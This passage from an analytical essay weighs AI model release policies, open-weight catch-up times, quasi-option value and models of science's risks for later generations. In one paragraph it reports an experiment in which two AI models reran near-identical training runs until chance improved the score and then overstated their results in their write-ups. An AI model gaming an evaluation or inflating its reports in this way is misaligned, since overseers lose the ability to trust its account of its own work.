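| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and lets approved or paying users run the model | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

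A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In the model's baseline, selected defenders need just under five months on average, and a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders instead need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time, and making it longer hardly helps. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

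Safeguards can be worth having even though experts can remove them, because they deter some opportunists. But they also get in the way of legitimate work. In Commey's model, releasing weights with few safeguards is best mainly when there is almost no opportunistic misuse for safeguards to prevent.

The percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of those it led by less than 0.01, compared with a median lead of 0.227 across all the combinations.

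The number of opportunists had a larger effect than the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. For adversary speed, the share fell only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. These comparisons also depend on the ranges. Commey calls the inputs illustrative and lists six that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes. The model is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure before a release than for choosing a policy.

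### A discount rate that leaves out later generations

At a discount rate of 0.35 a year, a harm one year away counts for 70% of a present one, and a harm 30 years away counts for e^(−10.5), or about 0.003%. A disaster that killed a million people in 2056 would count for about as much as one that killed 28 people today. The first ten years receive 97% of the weight. Rawls, who rejected giving people less weight because they live later, could not accept such a rate as a measure of what one generation owes another. Arrow tentatively accepted a rate of 1%, but that would leave a harm 30 years away with 74% of its weight.

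As calibrated, Commey's model gives almost no guidance about later generations. Commey was mainly studying security over the next few years, where the discount rate is easier to defend. Part of the rate could represent obsolescence, since a capability that newer systems replace within about three years has little effect afterwards.

The model can also include lasting harm as a one-time loss, since nobody can recall published weights. For safeguarded open weights, Commey sets this loss at 0.38, only slightly more than one year of the release's broad benefits (0.34). The number is an assumption, and Commey lets the user decide how much a catastrophe should count. How the model accounts for people born after 2050 therefore depends almost entirely on a figure that someone has to choose beforehand.

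Lowering the discount rate would not be enough to fix this. The model's yearly benefits and harms continue forever at the same level, so with a rate of 1%, weights released in 2026 would still be as useful and as dangerous in 2126. A version for later generations would need one rate for how quickly weights go out of date and a much lower one for lasting effects. If a release caused a permanent loss of 0.01 a year, the discounted total would be about 0.03 at Commey's rate but 1 at a rate of 1%, nearly three times the lead that safeguarded open weights have over controlled access at the baseline. A permanent gain of the same size, such as a method that researchers keep building on, would count equally in favour of release.

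The irreversible loss should also depend on what would happen if the first laboratory didn't release its model. If a competitor would publish a similar model a year later, the first laboratory's release would only bring the permanent loss forward by a year, so the loss it causes would be about 0.01 instead of 1. Commey keeps the loss the same however quickly substitutes arrive. Commey also keeps opportunistic misuse under controlled access at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release, even though a competitor's open release would give opportunists access too. Where substitutes are mainly open models, both assumptions probably make controlled access look better than it is.

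The exponential waiting times also make it difficult to study foreclosure with this model, because at a constant rate somebody always finds a substitute eventually. At a rate of 0.70 a year, the chance that defenders still lack one after ten years is less than 0.1%, so successors get the capability whatever the laboratory does. To represent a choice that withholding keeps open, the model would need either some chance that nobody ever finds the technique or a rate that falls when laboratories agree to stop looking. Commey suggests other waiting-time distributions and a better treatment of rare, lasting losses as future work.

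### How soon open models catch up

For model weights, the evidence suggests that substitutes arrive quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index combining many tests and measured each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. At their release, Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

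Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across general abilities between January and May 2026. In October 2026, Barry's analysis for the same group, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the leading open-weight model for computer security with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put the gap in this field at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

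The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that some models had seen the public questions in training. Raschka's figure of three months may therefore be too short for unpublished tasks.

All these gaps are shorter than the average waits in Commey's baseline, but they measure something different. An open model becomes available to adversaries and defenders on the same day, so adversaries get a head start by this route only if they can put the model to use sooner, for example because they already have the chips. When Commey added delays in putting the model to use to the baseline, immediate safeguarded release did better than the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model before adversaries did.

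The gaps also show how fast others catch up with models already on sale. Competitors can test those models, learn from their answers and see what is possible. A company that told nobody about its model might stay ahead for longer. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the first such model preceded an open one by more than 93 days.

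A delay of a few months can be very useful if defenders need only that long, as they might to patch the most important software, but it is trivial for someone born in 2050. A single company that withholds its weights while others keep releasing theirs can give its contemporaries time to prepare, but it cannot leave the decision to a later generation.

### Whether AI can reinvent a technique

Shevlane and Dafoe mention two master's students at Brown University who built and published their own version of GPT-2 in 2019 to show that withholding the weights was futile. The students already had OpenAI's description of how the model worked. Replacing withheld weights takes data, computing power and a known method, but if the method itself is secret, someone has to think of it first.

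In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could do that thinking. The experiment was based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The researchers chose two models that had never seen the paper on this technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They gave each one 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and asked for a new technique that would beat a strong existing method. The models could succeed with any adequate substitute and did not have to rediscover the original technique.

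Neither model came close to matching the human technique's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

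If AI systems could cheaply reinvent recent techniques, withholding one would achieve little, because anyone with enough chips could recover it. The result suggests that this was not yet possible in 2026. The evidence on weights points the other way, so a laboratory may delay others for much longer by keeping a technique secret than by withholding a finished model. A longer delay gives people more time to prepare for a dangerous technique, but it also makes them wait longer for a useful one.

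The experiment covered one technique, with a budget of thousands of dollars. A competing company can spend far more, and its human researchers can direct the AI. Owen and Bye also describe progress as exceptionally fast. A technique that AI could not reinvent in 2026 may be easy for it in 2030, so present limits are no reason to expect a secret to last a generation.

Knowing about the technique did not solve the problem either. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and the researchers gave Fable 5 its full text in a separate trial, but none of them matched the original result. Shevlane and Dafoe call this difficulty in applying a published method "absorption". It reduces both the benefit and the danger of publishing a method without working code, but it protects people less as AI improves.

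Techniques are easier to leak than model weights. A thief has to copy an enormous file to steal a large model, but a researcher who changes jobs can carry the main idea of a technique in their head.

### Discoveries that more than one person made

People have often made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and asked whether inventions are inevitable once the necessary earlier knowledge exists. Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later studied 264 such cases. Two people or teams had made 179 of the discoveries, three had made 51, and four had made 17.

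In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two men grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton's figures. Each man has a 63% chance of grabbing an apple that at least one other man also grabs. But 368 apples go untouched, so many discoveries within reach go unmade at any one time.

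The chance of duplication rises as a field gets more crowded. In a simple model where researchers arrive at discoveries at random, having three researchers for every discovery gives a 95% chance that someone else will make the same one. Many well-funded groups are looking for better ways to train AI, so if one group withholds a method that clearly improves performance, another will probably find it. A technique that few people want, or that requires an unusual combination of skills, is more likely to remain known only to its discoverer.

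Historical lists are an imperfect guide to how often people make the same discovery independently. Their compilers sometimes counted two similar ideas as one discovery, which makes duplication look more common. But Merton pointed out that researchers often abandon a project when someone else publishes first, and that many of them would have succeeded, which makes duplication look less common. The lists also can't include a secret that nobody ever rediscovered or revealed.

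When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but did not publish the details. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with an account of its own method. Moonshot described a similar approach within days. Competitors had learned from OpenAI's announcement that the general idea worked, which probably saved them a lot of time.

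In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method now called RSA, and the agency kept it secret. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977 and published it. Secrecy had kept the method from the public for four years, and when GCHQ revealed Cocks's work in 1997, people were already using RSA all over the world.

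Another cryptographic secret lasted longer. By 1974 researchers at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers by comparing how they encrypt slightly different messages. IBM strengthened its own cipher against the attack but kept the technique secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency, which thought publication would reduce the country's advantage. Eli Biham and Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it in 1990. For about 16 years, designers outside a small circle had built ciphers without knowing about one of the main ways to break them.

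The Chamberlens, a family of doctors and midwives in England, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than a century from about 1600. The instrument could save a mother or baby when a birth had stopped progressing. By the 1730s, when other practitioners were openly describing forceps, several generations of women had gone without them. Among those generations, only the Chamberlens' heirs could decide whether to share the design.

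## Comparing a release that cannot be recalled with waiting

The Chamberlens' heirs could have published the design of the forceps in any year, but nobody could have made it secret again. AI developers face the same asymmetry with techniques and model weights.

A release cannot be recalled, while waiting leaves the choice open, which suggests that a laboratory in doubt should wait. Economists have studied this argument since the 1970s, mostly with examples about land and forests. They found that waiting has extra value only under certain conditions, and that acting at once may still be better.

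### The value of deciding later

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners could not get the old forests back after building the road, but if they waited, they could still build it later, when they might know more about what the forests are worth. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced quasi-option value, which such planners overlook.

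Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the formula. For a technique that a laboratory could either release or withhold next year, it amounts to:

quasi-option value = average of the better outcomes − better of the average outcomes

To find the first term, we take the outcome of the better choice in each possible situation and average those outcomes. This is what the laboratory can expect if it learns the facts before choosing. To find the second, we average the outcomes of each choice across all the situations and take the higher average. This is what the laboratory can expect if it learns nothing. The first term is never smaller than the second, because the laboratory can always ignore what it learns.

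Quasi-option value is therefore never negative, but waiting can still be the wrong decision. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's own caution that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Fisher and Hanemann also warn against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit, since a correct estimate of what waiting is worth, including the value of what people will learn, already includes it.

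### A technique with a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous

Suppose that a technique brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods if it is public. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does 15 units of harm if it is public in the second period. Just before the second period, the laboratory learns whether the technique is dangerous.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
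|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 − 15 = −13 | 0.5 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits would approve it. Waiting is still better by 0.4.

An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would make the mistake Henry described. A release in the second period is worth 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, on average, so the analyst would expect never to release the technique later. Waiting would then seem worth nothing, and releasing now would look better. By Fisher's formula, quasi-option value is the 0.9 that this analyst misses. OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead defines it as the gain over the best choice people could commit to today, which is 0.4. Waiting is the better choice under both definitions.

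Someone else may also be able to release the technique. Let q be the probability that they release it in the second period even if the laboratory does not. If the technique is safe, this makes no difference, because the laboratory would have released it then anyway. If it is dangerous, their release gives society 1 − 15, or −14. Waiting is now worth 0.9 − 1.4q, so releasing at once is better if q is more than about 0.29. q may well be higher than that for model weights, which competitors often match within months, and may be lower for a secret technique.

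In general, let b be the benefit in each period, p the probability of danger and D the harm:

- releasing now is worth 2b − pD
- waiting is worth (1 − p)b − pq(D − b), provided that D is greater than b

Waiting is therefore better when p(1 − q)(D − b) > b. The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents, and the right side is the first-period benefit it gives up. In the example, these are 1.4(1 − q) and 1.

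### How the assumptions affect the answer

A high discount rate can remove the small margin between 1.4 and 1. If the periods are a year apart and future outcomes are discounted at 35% a year, as in Commey's model, the prevented loss shrinks to about 0.99, and releasing now is slightly better even if nobody else would release the technique. At Arrow's rate of 1% a year, waiting is still better.

How long the benefits and the harm last also matters for successors. If the second period is long enough to bring 6 units of benefit, but the harm is still a single loss of 15, the prevented loss is 0.1 × (15 − 6), or 0.9, and releasing now is better. If the harm also recurs six times, for a total of 90, the prevented loss rises to 8.4 and waiting is far better. A long future therefore favours waiting only if the harm lasts along with the benefits, or is very large.

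The formula counts benefits and harms to everyone, but a company may not. If it would bear only a tenth of the harm, it would value releasing now at 1.85 and waiting at 0.9. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* concludes more generally that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Governments have a related problem, since *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* finds that decision-makers choose precaution more often when they act in both periods. Someone who withholds a technique for the sake of later generations gives up benefits now so that other people can decide later.

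The example also treats release as all or nothing. When harm builds up with use, as it does with greenhouse gases, the prospect of better information can justify either more caution now or less. People can cut back later if the news is bad, which is a reason to continue for now, but they will then have more accumulated damage to deal with. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that which effect is larger depends on how people value consumption. In one standard case, expecting to learn more justifies greater caution only if θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is below 1. Arrow cited estimates of up to 1.5, so it is unclear whether this condition holds. A decision about one set of weights is close to all or nothing, but a policy on how many powerful models to release each year is more like the case the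 paper studies.

Few estimates exist of how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but that more conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more. A release decision may be similar, since the answer in the example depends at least as much on D and q as on the formula.

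### Whether waiting teaches anything

The most important assumption is that the laboratory will learn something by waiting. If it learns nothing by the second period, waiting is worth 0 in the example, while releasing at once is still worth 0.5.

Partial learning may also not be enough to justify waiting. Suppose that a review before the second period detects a dangerous technique with probability s and never flags a safe one. If the laboratory releases every technique that passes, waiting is better only when s(1 − q) is more than about 0.71. A review that detects 80% of dangerous techniques therefore justifies waiting if nobody else will release the technique (q = 0), but not if there is a 20% chance that someone will (q = 0.2).

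Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information people can get without acting from information they can get only by acting. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest is standing. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann think environmental decisions are usually more like the forest example, because the main uncertainty is about the damage, which people can research without acting.

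Economists disagree about which kind of learning applies to AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the dangers as time passes, regardless of how many industries use the technology. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and that if it does, it will take ten years on average. After ten years without one, they should lower their estimate to about 4%. Under this assumption, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage. If potential damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

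Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms show up only when people use the technology, so they learn nothing by waiting. If they can reverse adoption, adopting rapidly can be best even when they expect an initial loss. For example, suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does 8 units of damage in each period. The expected result of the first period is a loss of 0.6. If people then know whether the system is harmful and can withdraw it, the expected gain in the second period is 0.8, for a total of 0.2. If they cannot withdraw it, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.6 in each period. Gans finds that partial adoption is sometimes best when people cannot reverse it, since it can reveal some harms while limiting the permanent damage.

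Developers can test an AI model's ability to write malware without releasing the model, but they may learn how a chatbot affects friendships or schooling only once it is widely used. Releasing a model's weights publicly is a poor way to learn about either, because people cannot undo the release when they find a problem. They can still use what they learn to prepare defences or decide about the next model.

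A limited trial avoids some of this difficulty. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator should either permit a release at once or first require a test on a limited group, then use the results to decide whether to allow wider use. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. In their model, the chance that a test reveals the risks rises quickly with the first users and more slowly after that. Under one setting, where a million users would certainly reveal the risks, 10,000 users have a 10% chance of doing so and 250,000 have a 50% chance.

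In the worked example, suppose the laboratory offers the technique through a hosted service in the first period, with a benefit of 0.3 and no danger. If the trial is as informative as waiting, the total is 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.2, which is better than either releasing or withholding. A hosted trial can't show everything that people would do with the weights, because outsiders can't retrain the model freely. The laboratory could ask testers to retrain a private copy, though a small team will probably think of fewer uses than the whole world would.

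Tests also have to be informative enough to affect the decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the launch of AI that could greatly outperform people, assuming that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass three in a row 73% of the time, and one with a 20% risk 51% of the time. A developer whose system passed all three would therefore learn little about which of the two it had. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers can and will act on the results.

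The best moment to stop and learn depends on how research progresses. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the AI system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he often favours fast development followed by a short pause before launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that learning first is best if research is equally productive throughout and its results remain useful for later models. Postponing research can be better only if stronger models make it more productive and early findings would go out of date. Even then, the laboratory is less protected in the meantime, which can outweigh the gain.

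### What withholding can destroy

A release cannot be recalled, but waiting is not fully reversible either, because people die while a laboratory waits. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at about 170,000 a day, from disease, ageing and other causes.

In Bostrom's model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without the new AI, so about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. For someone who wants to maximise their chance of living to see the benefits, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points. The optimal wait is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when research moves at a speed in between. Most optimal waits are less than ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and progress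 is slow.

These results cover only people alive today. If future people count too, as they must in a decision about successors, Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be justified when they make humanity's survival more likely.

A withheld technique can also be lost if nobody preserves it. If the chance that someone can still use the technique in the second period is k, waiting is worth 0.9k, so it beats releasing now only if k is more than about 0.56. That condition is easy to meet for a delay of one year, but much harder for a delay of 50 years.

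Withholding may also give a company or government that alone has an important technique time to gain a lead that nobody can overcome. Suppose that such permanent control would do 15 units of harm, the same as the dangerous technique. If waiting brings a 2.7% chance of it, the 0.4 advantage of waiting disappears. Some supporters of delay try to address this problem. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 while requiring more transparency from laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries.

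Defenders of waiting can reply that most of these losses are limited. A delay like the one over Celera's genes mostly harms people who needed the results in the meantime, whereas a release that leads to a catastrophe could leave later generations with nothing. This reply is convincing when the delay is short, someone will review the decision, and the technique is useful but not essential.

The reply fails if the holder's power becomes permanent or the knowledge disappears for good. It also fails if people need the technique to prevent another disaster, as they needed the genome of the Covid-19 virus. The OECD describes a similar conflict over climate change, where countries cannot recover money spent on controls and cannot easily reverse the warming. In such cases, both choices are partly irreversible, so we have to compare the size and probability of each loss.

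A delay can also become permanent because nobody has to end it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that not every chance to wait is a real option. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limit on losses and a meaningful decision to make. A company that says it may publish a technique "when the time is right" gives successors none of these.

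### What it means to have more options

Supporters of release and supporters of withholding can both say that their policy leaves successors more options. Brown Weiss's duty to conserve options seems to require a way to tell which set of options is larger or better. Economists call the options available to someone an "opportunity set".

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started with three conditions that seem reasonable:

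1. All sets with only one option offer the same freedom of choice, because they offer no choice at all.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than only one of them.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that ranking sets by their number of options is the only way to satisfy all three conditions. The first condition makes a set containing only A equal to a set containing only B. The third keeps them equal when we add C to both. Repeating this shows that all sets of the same size are equal, and the second condition then ranks larger sets above smaller ones. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the result "naive".

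Counting options fails when they are similar. Suppose one generation inherits only a cure for tuberculosis and another inherits only a cure for malaria in a blue tablet. If both also get the malaria cure in a white tablet, each has two options, so the rule ranks them equally. But the first generation can now cure two diseases and the second only one. The third condition causes this failure, because an addition is worth less to people who already have something like it.

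The count also depends on how people describe the options, and the rule gives no way to choose between descriptions. In the worked example, a laboratory that waits has two options in the second period (release or withhold), while one that has already released has only one. Counting these options always favours waiting, however useful the technique is. If we instead count everything people could do with a published technique, release gets a much higher count than waiting.

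We could instead weight options by how much people value them. Foster (2010), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, compares opportunity sets using a collection of preferences. Depending on which preferences the collection includes, his method can value only the best option in each set or give every option the same value, which is the same as counting options. The useful cases for successors are probably between these extremes, since we know some, but not all, of what they will want.

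Suppose later people are equally likely to care most about space travel or medicine. A technique for the field they prefer is worth 10 to them, and a technique for the other field is worth 2. If they inherit only the space technique, its expected value is 6. If they inherit both, they can choose the one they prefer and get 10. The medical technique therefore adds 4, while a near copy of the space technique would add nothing. The calculation is the same as for quasi-option value, except that the uncertainty is about people's wishes rather than about danger. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies similar reasoning to nature and finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful reason for conservation.

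An option is also worth little to people who cannot use it. If a model is worth 10 to anyone who can run it, but only 5% of people have the equipment, its direct value averages 0.5 per person. A simpler model that is worth 4 to each user, and that 60% of people can run on their phones, averages 2.4. The more advanced model may still be the better bequest if the few who can run it use it to develop a medicine that everyone receives.

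Access is harder to value when one person's option threatens others. In the lecture slides *Freedom*, Ryan (2012) points out that this kind of ranking takes the possible options as given and so ignores "negative freedoms", meaning freedom from interference by other people. That is a serious omission for AI. If a published model lets 1,000 people do useful work and one person shut down a hospital, all 1,001 gain an option, but the hospital's patients lose some of theirs.

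A release review would therefore have to assess what each group gains and loses. Commey recommends that reviews report how easily each group could find a substitute, how much protection defenders would actually put in place, what new misuse would become possible, and which losses each policy could plausibly avoid. Adding these up still requires deciding how much one group's options matter compared with another's. People alive today have to make a first attempt at this for successors they cannot consult. They can reduce the harm from mistakes by giving extra weight to options that people with very different aims would want, such as health and the ability to change their institutions.

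## Whether faster science is worth its risk of catastrophe

A laboratory can consider one technique at a time, but research funders speed up useful and dangerous discoveries together. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, some of the dangerous discoveries could devastate civilisation. Several economists have therefore asked whether later generations would be better off if science as a whole advanced faster or slower.

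### A one-year pause in science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) imagines that the world stops doing science for one year and then resumes as before. He compares the income and health people would lose with what they would gain by postponing a dangerous period. The danger he considers is engineered viruses rather than AI itself.

Clancy credits technological progress with one percentage point of yearly income growth. Companies could keep developing older discoveries during a one-year pause in science, so he assumes that growth would eventually fall to 0.75% for one year, leaving incomes permanently about 0.25% lower. World life expectancy has been rising by about a third of a year annually. He attributes 56% of that rise to science, so each person would lose about ten weeks of life because of the pause.

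These benefits arrive slowly. Clancy assumes a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. The dangers may arrive much sooner, because a virus can cross the world in weeks. He also assumes that a "time of perils" begins around 2038, when small groups become able to design very deadly viruses, and that everyone's yearly risk of death then rises by d. Pausing science for a year delays this period by a year.

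Clancy first works through a simplified case. A parent cares about a child and a future grandchild, who will each have a lifetime well-being of U. If an extra year of danger raises the child's risk of death by d, the expected loss is 2dU, because the grandchild will never be born if the child dies. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the extra year of science, which raises lifetime well-being by 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health, or 0.386% in total. The loss equals the gain when d is half of that total, or about 0.2%. If d is lower, the parent should want science to continue.

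Clancy's preferred model follows whole populations and assumes that health gains shrink over time. It compares the benefit of spending a dollar on science with the benefit of giving that dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Estimate of the danger | Extra yearly risk of death (d) | Return to $1 of science |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous period | 0% | 69 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 68 times |
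| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 48 times |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | 0 |

The two estimates come from a tournament in which "superforecasters", people with good records of short-term forecasting, debated long-term risks with specialists. Clancy used forecasts from up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. He compares the superforecasters' figure to an extra pandemic every 48 years, each as deadly as Covid-19 was in 2021, and the experts' figure to one every two and a half years. Even on the experts' estimate, science does much more good than harm if civilisation survives.

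### When nobody is left to inherit

The answer can change if a pandemic might end civilisation, because the loss then includes everyone who would have lived later. Clancy derives a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% from the superforecasters' answers and 0.0229% from the experts', which is more than 140 times as high.

His results imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the whole world's present well-being, or 11 days, on the superforecasters' estimate, and about 0.02 years on the experts'. Against this, we have to set the extinction risk from one more dangerous year multiplied by the value of the future that extinction would destroy. The two are equal when that future is worth:

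- superforecasters: 0.03 / 0.0000016, or about 19,000 years of present world well-being
- experts: 0.02 / 0.00023, or about 95 years (using unrounded figures)

Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another 1,000 years should therefore continue science if they accept the superforecasters' estimate, but pause it if they accept the experts'. Discounting the future at Arrow's tentative rate of 1% a year does not settle the matter, because pausing is still better on the experts' estimate in this model.

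Clancy prefers the superforecasters' figures. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who did worst at this put it at 7%. Participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they were pessimistic in general. In an earlier exercise, experts' midpoint estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but apparently only one occurred.

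The record of attacks is weak evidence. Even if the expected number of independent attacks had been 2.75, there would have been about a 24% chance of seeing one or none. The other two points are more persuasive, but they concern people's general judgement, and none of the three shows that an extinction estimate is accurate to within a factor of 100.

Clancy puts the chance that the experts are right at one in four. Even if they are, he thinks there is a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case pausing cannot delay the danger. If they have not, he gives a 50% chance that faster science would reduce extinction risk by bringing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

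Clancy declines to calculate an expected value from this, since a small chance of an enormous loss could dominate the result. For that 6% alone, a year of science adds 0.0014% to the risk of extinction, which is too much if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present well-being. But an equally large reduction in risk in the equally likely case where science brings defences sooner would cancel this increase. The answer then depends on whether research speeds up protection as much as danger, which his main model is not designed to explain.

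Some evidence suggests that research responds to danger. After May 2020, about 5% of new scientific papers concerned Covid-19. The experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of people will fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% later in the century. Clancy recommends funding faster science and protection separately, since a funder can do both.

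### What AI has changed in these estimates

Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. Most of this is the chance of transformative AI, which he put at 1.6% a year after considering forecasts from around 2023. AI has since advanced quickly enough to make a higher figure reasonable.

If the old trends have a 2% chance of ending each year, there is a 22% chance that they still hold in 74 years, when the benefits of today's science arrive. If the annual chance is 10%, that falls to 0.04%. The chance that they still hold in 15 years, when the danger begins, falls much less, from 74% to 21%. A higher annual chance therefore makes ordinary science look worse in the model, because nearly all its benefits fall in a period the model treats as unpredictable. Science might still be very valuable then, but the historical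 record would be a poor guide to its value.

The 74-year delay may also be too long. Someone with a phone can use a new model the day it is published. Medicines and power stations will still take years to test or build, so AI probably shortens the delay much more for some discoveries than for others. With a delay of 20 years and a 10% yearly chance of transformation, the trends have a 12% chance of still holding when the benefits arrive.

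Better AI also makes it more likely that a pause in biology would come too late. Clancy notes that language models could teach people to use dangerous knowledge that is already published. In a simpler version of his model, using the experts' mortality estimate, the return to science is 227 times if a pause could prevent the danger from starting immediately, but 305 times if the danger will start anyway. If AI lets people turn old papers into weapons, slowing biology gives up cures without removing the threat, and how quickly AI advances and how it is released matter more.

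Clancy left the risks of AI itself out of his calculation because most progress in AI comes from companies, not the universities he was studying. His favourable result for science therefore does not show whether faster AI research is safe.

### How much risk to accept for faster growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what chance of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. He made up the risk figure for illustration. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and if people survive, they keep the higher level of consumption forever.

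Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American, he takes this to be about $250,000 divided by $40,000, or roughly 6. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and has a 1% chance of destroying life worth 6 times consumption, so continuing is worthwhile because the expected loss is only 6% of consumption. But life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

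How soon this happens depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Let C be consumption as a multiple of today's level. If θ is 2, a year of life is worth 7C − 1, which is 6 today and reaches 10 when C is about 1.57. At 10% growth, consumption takes 4.5 years to rise by 57%, and the total risk of extinction over that time is about 4%.

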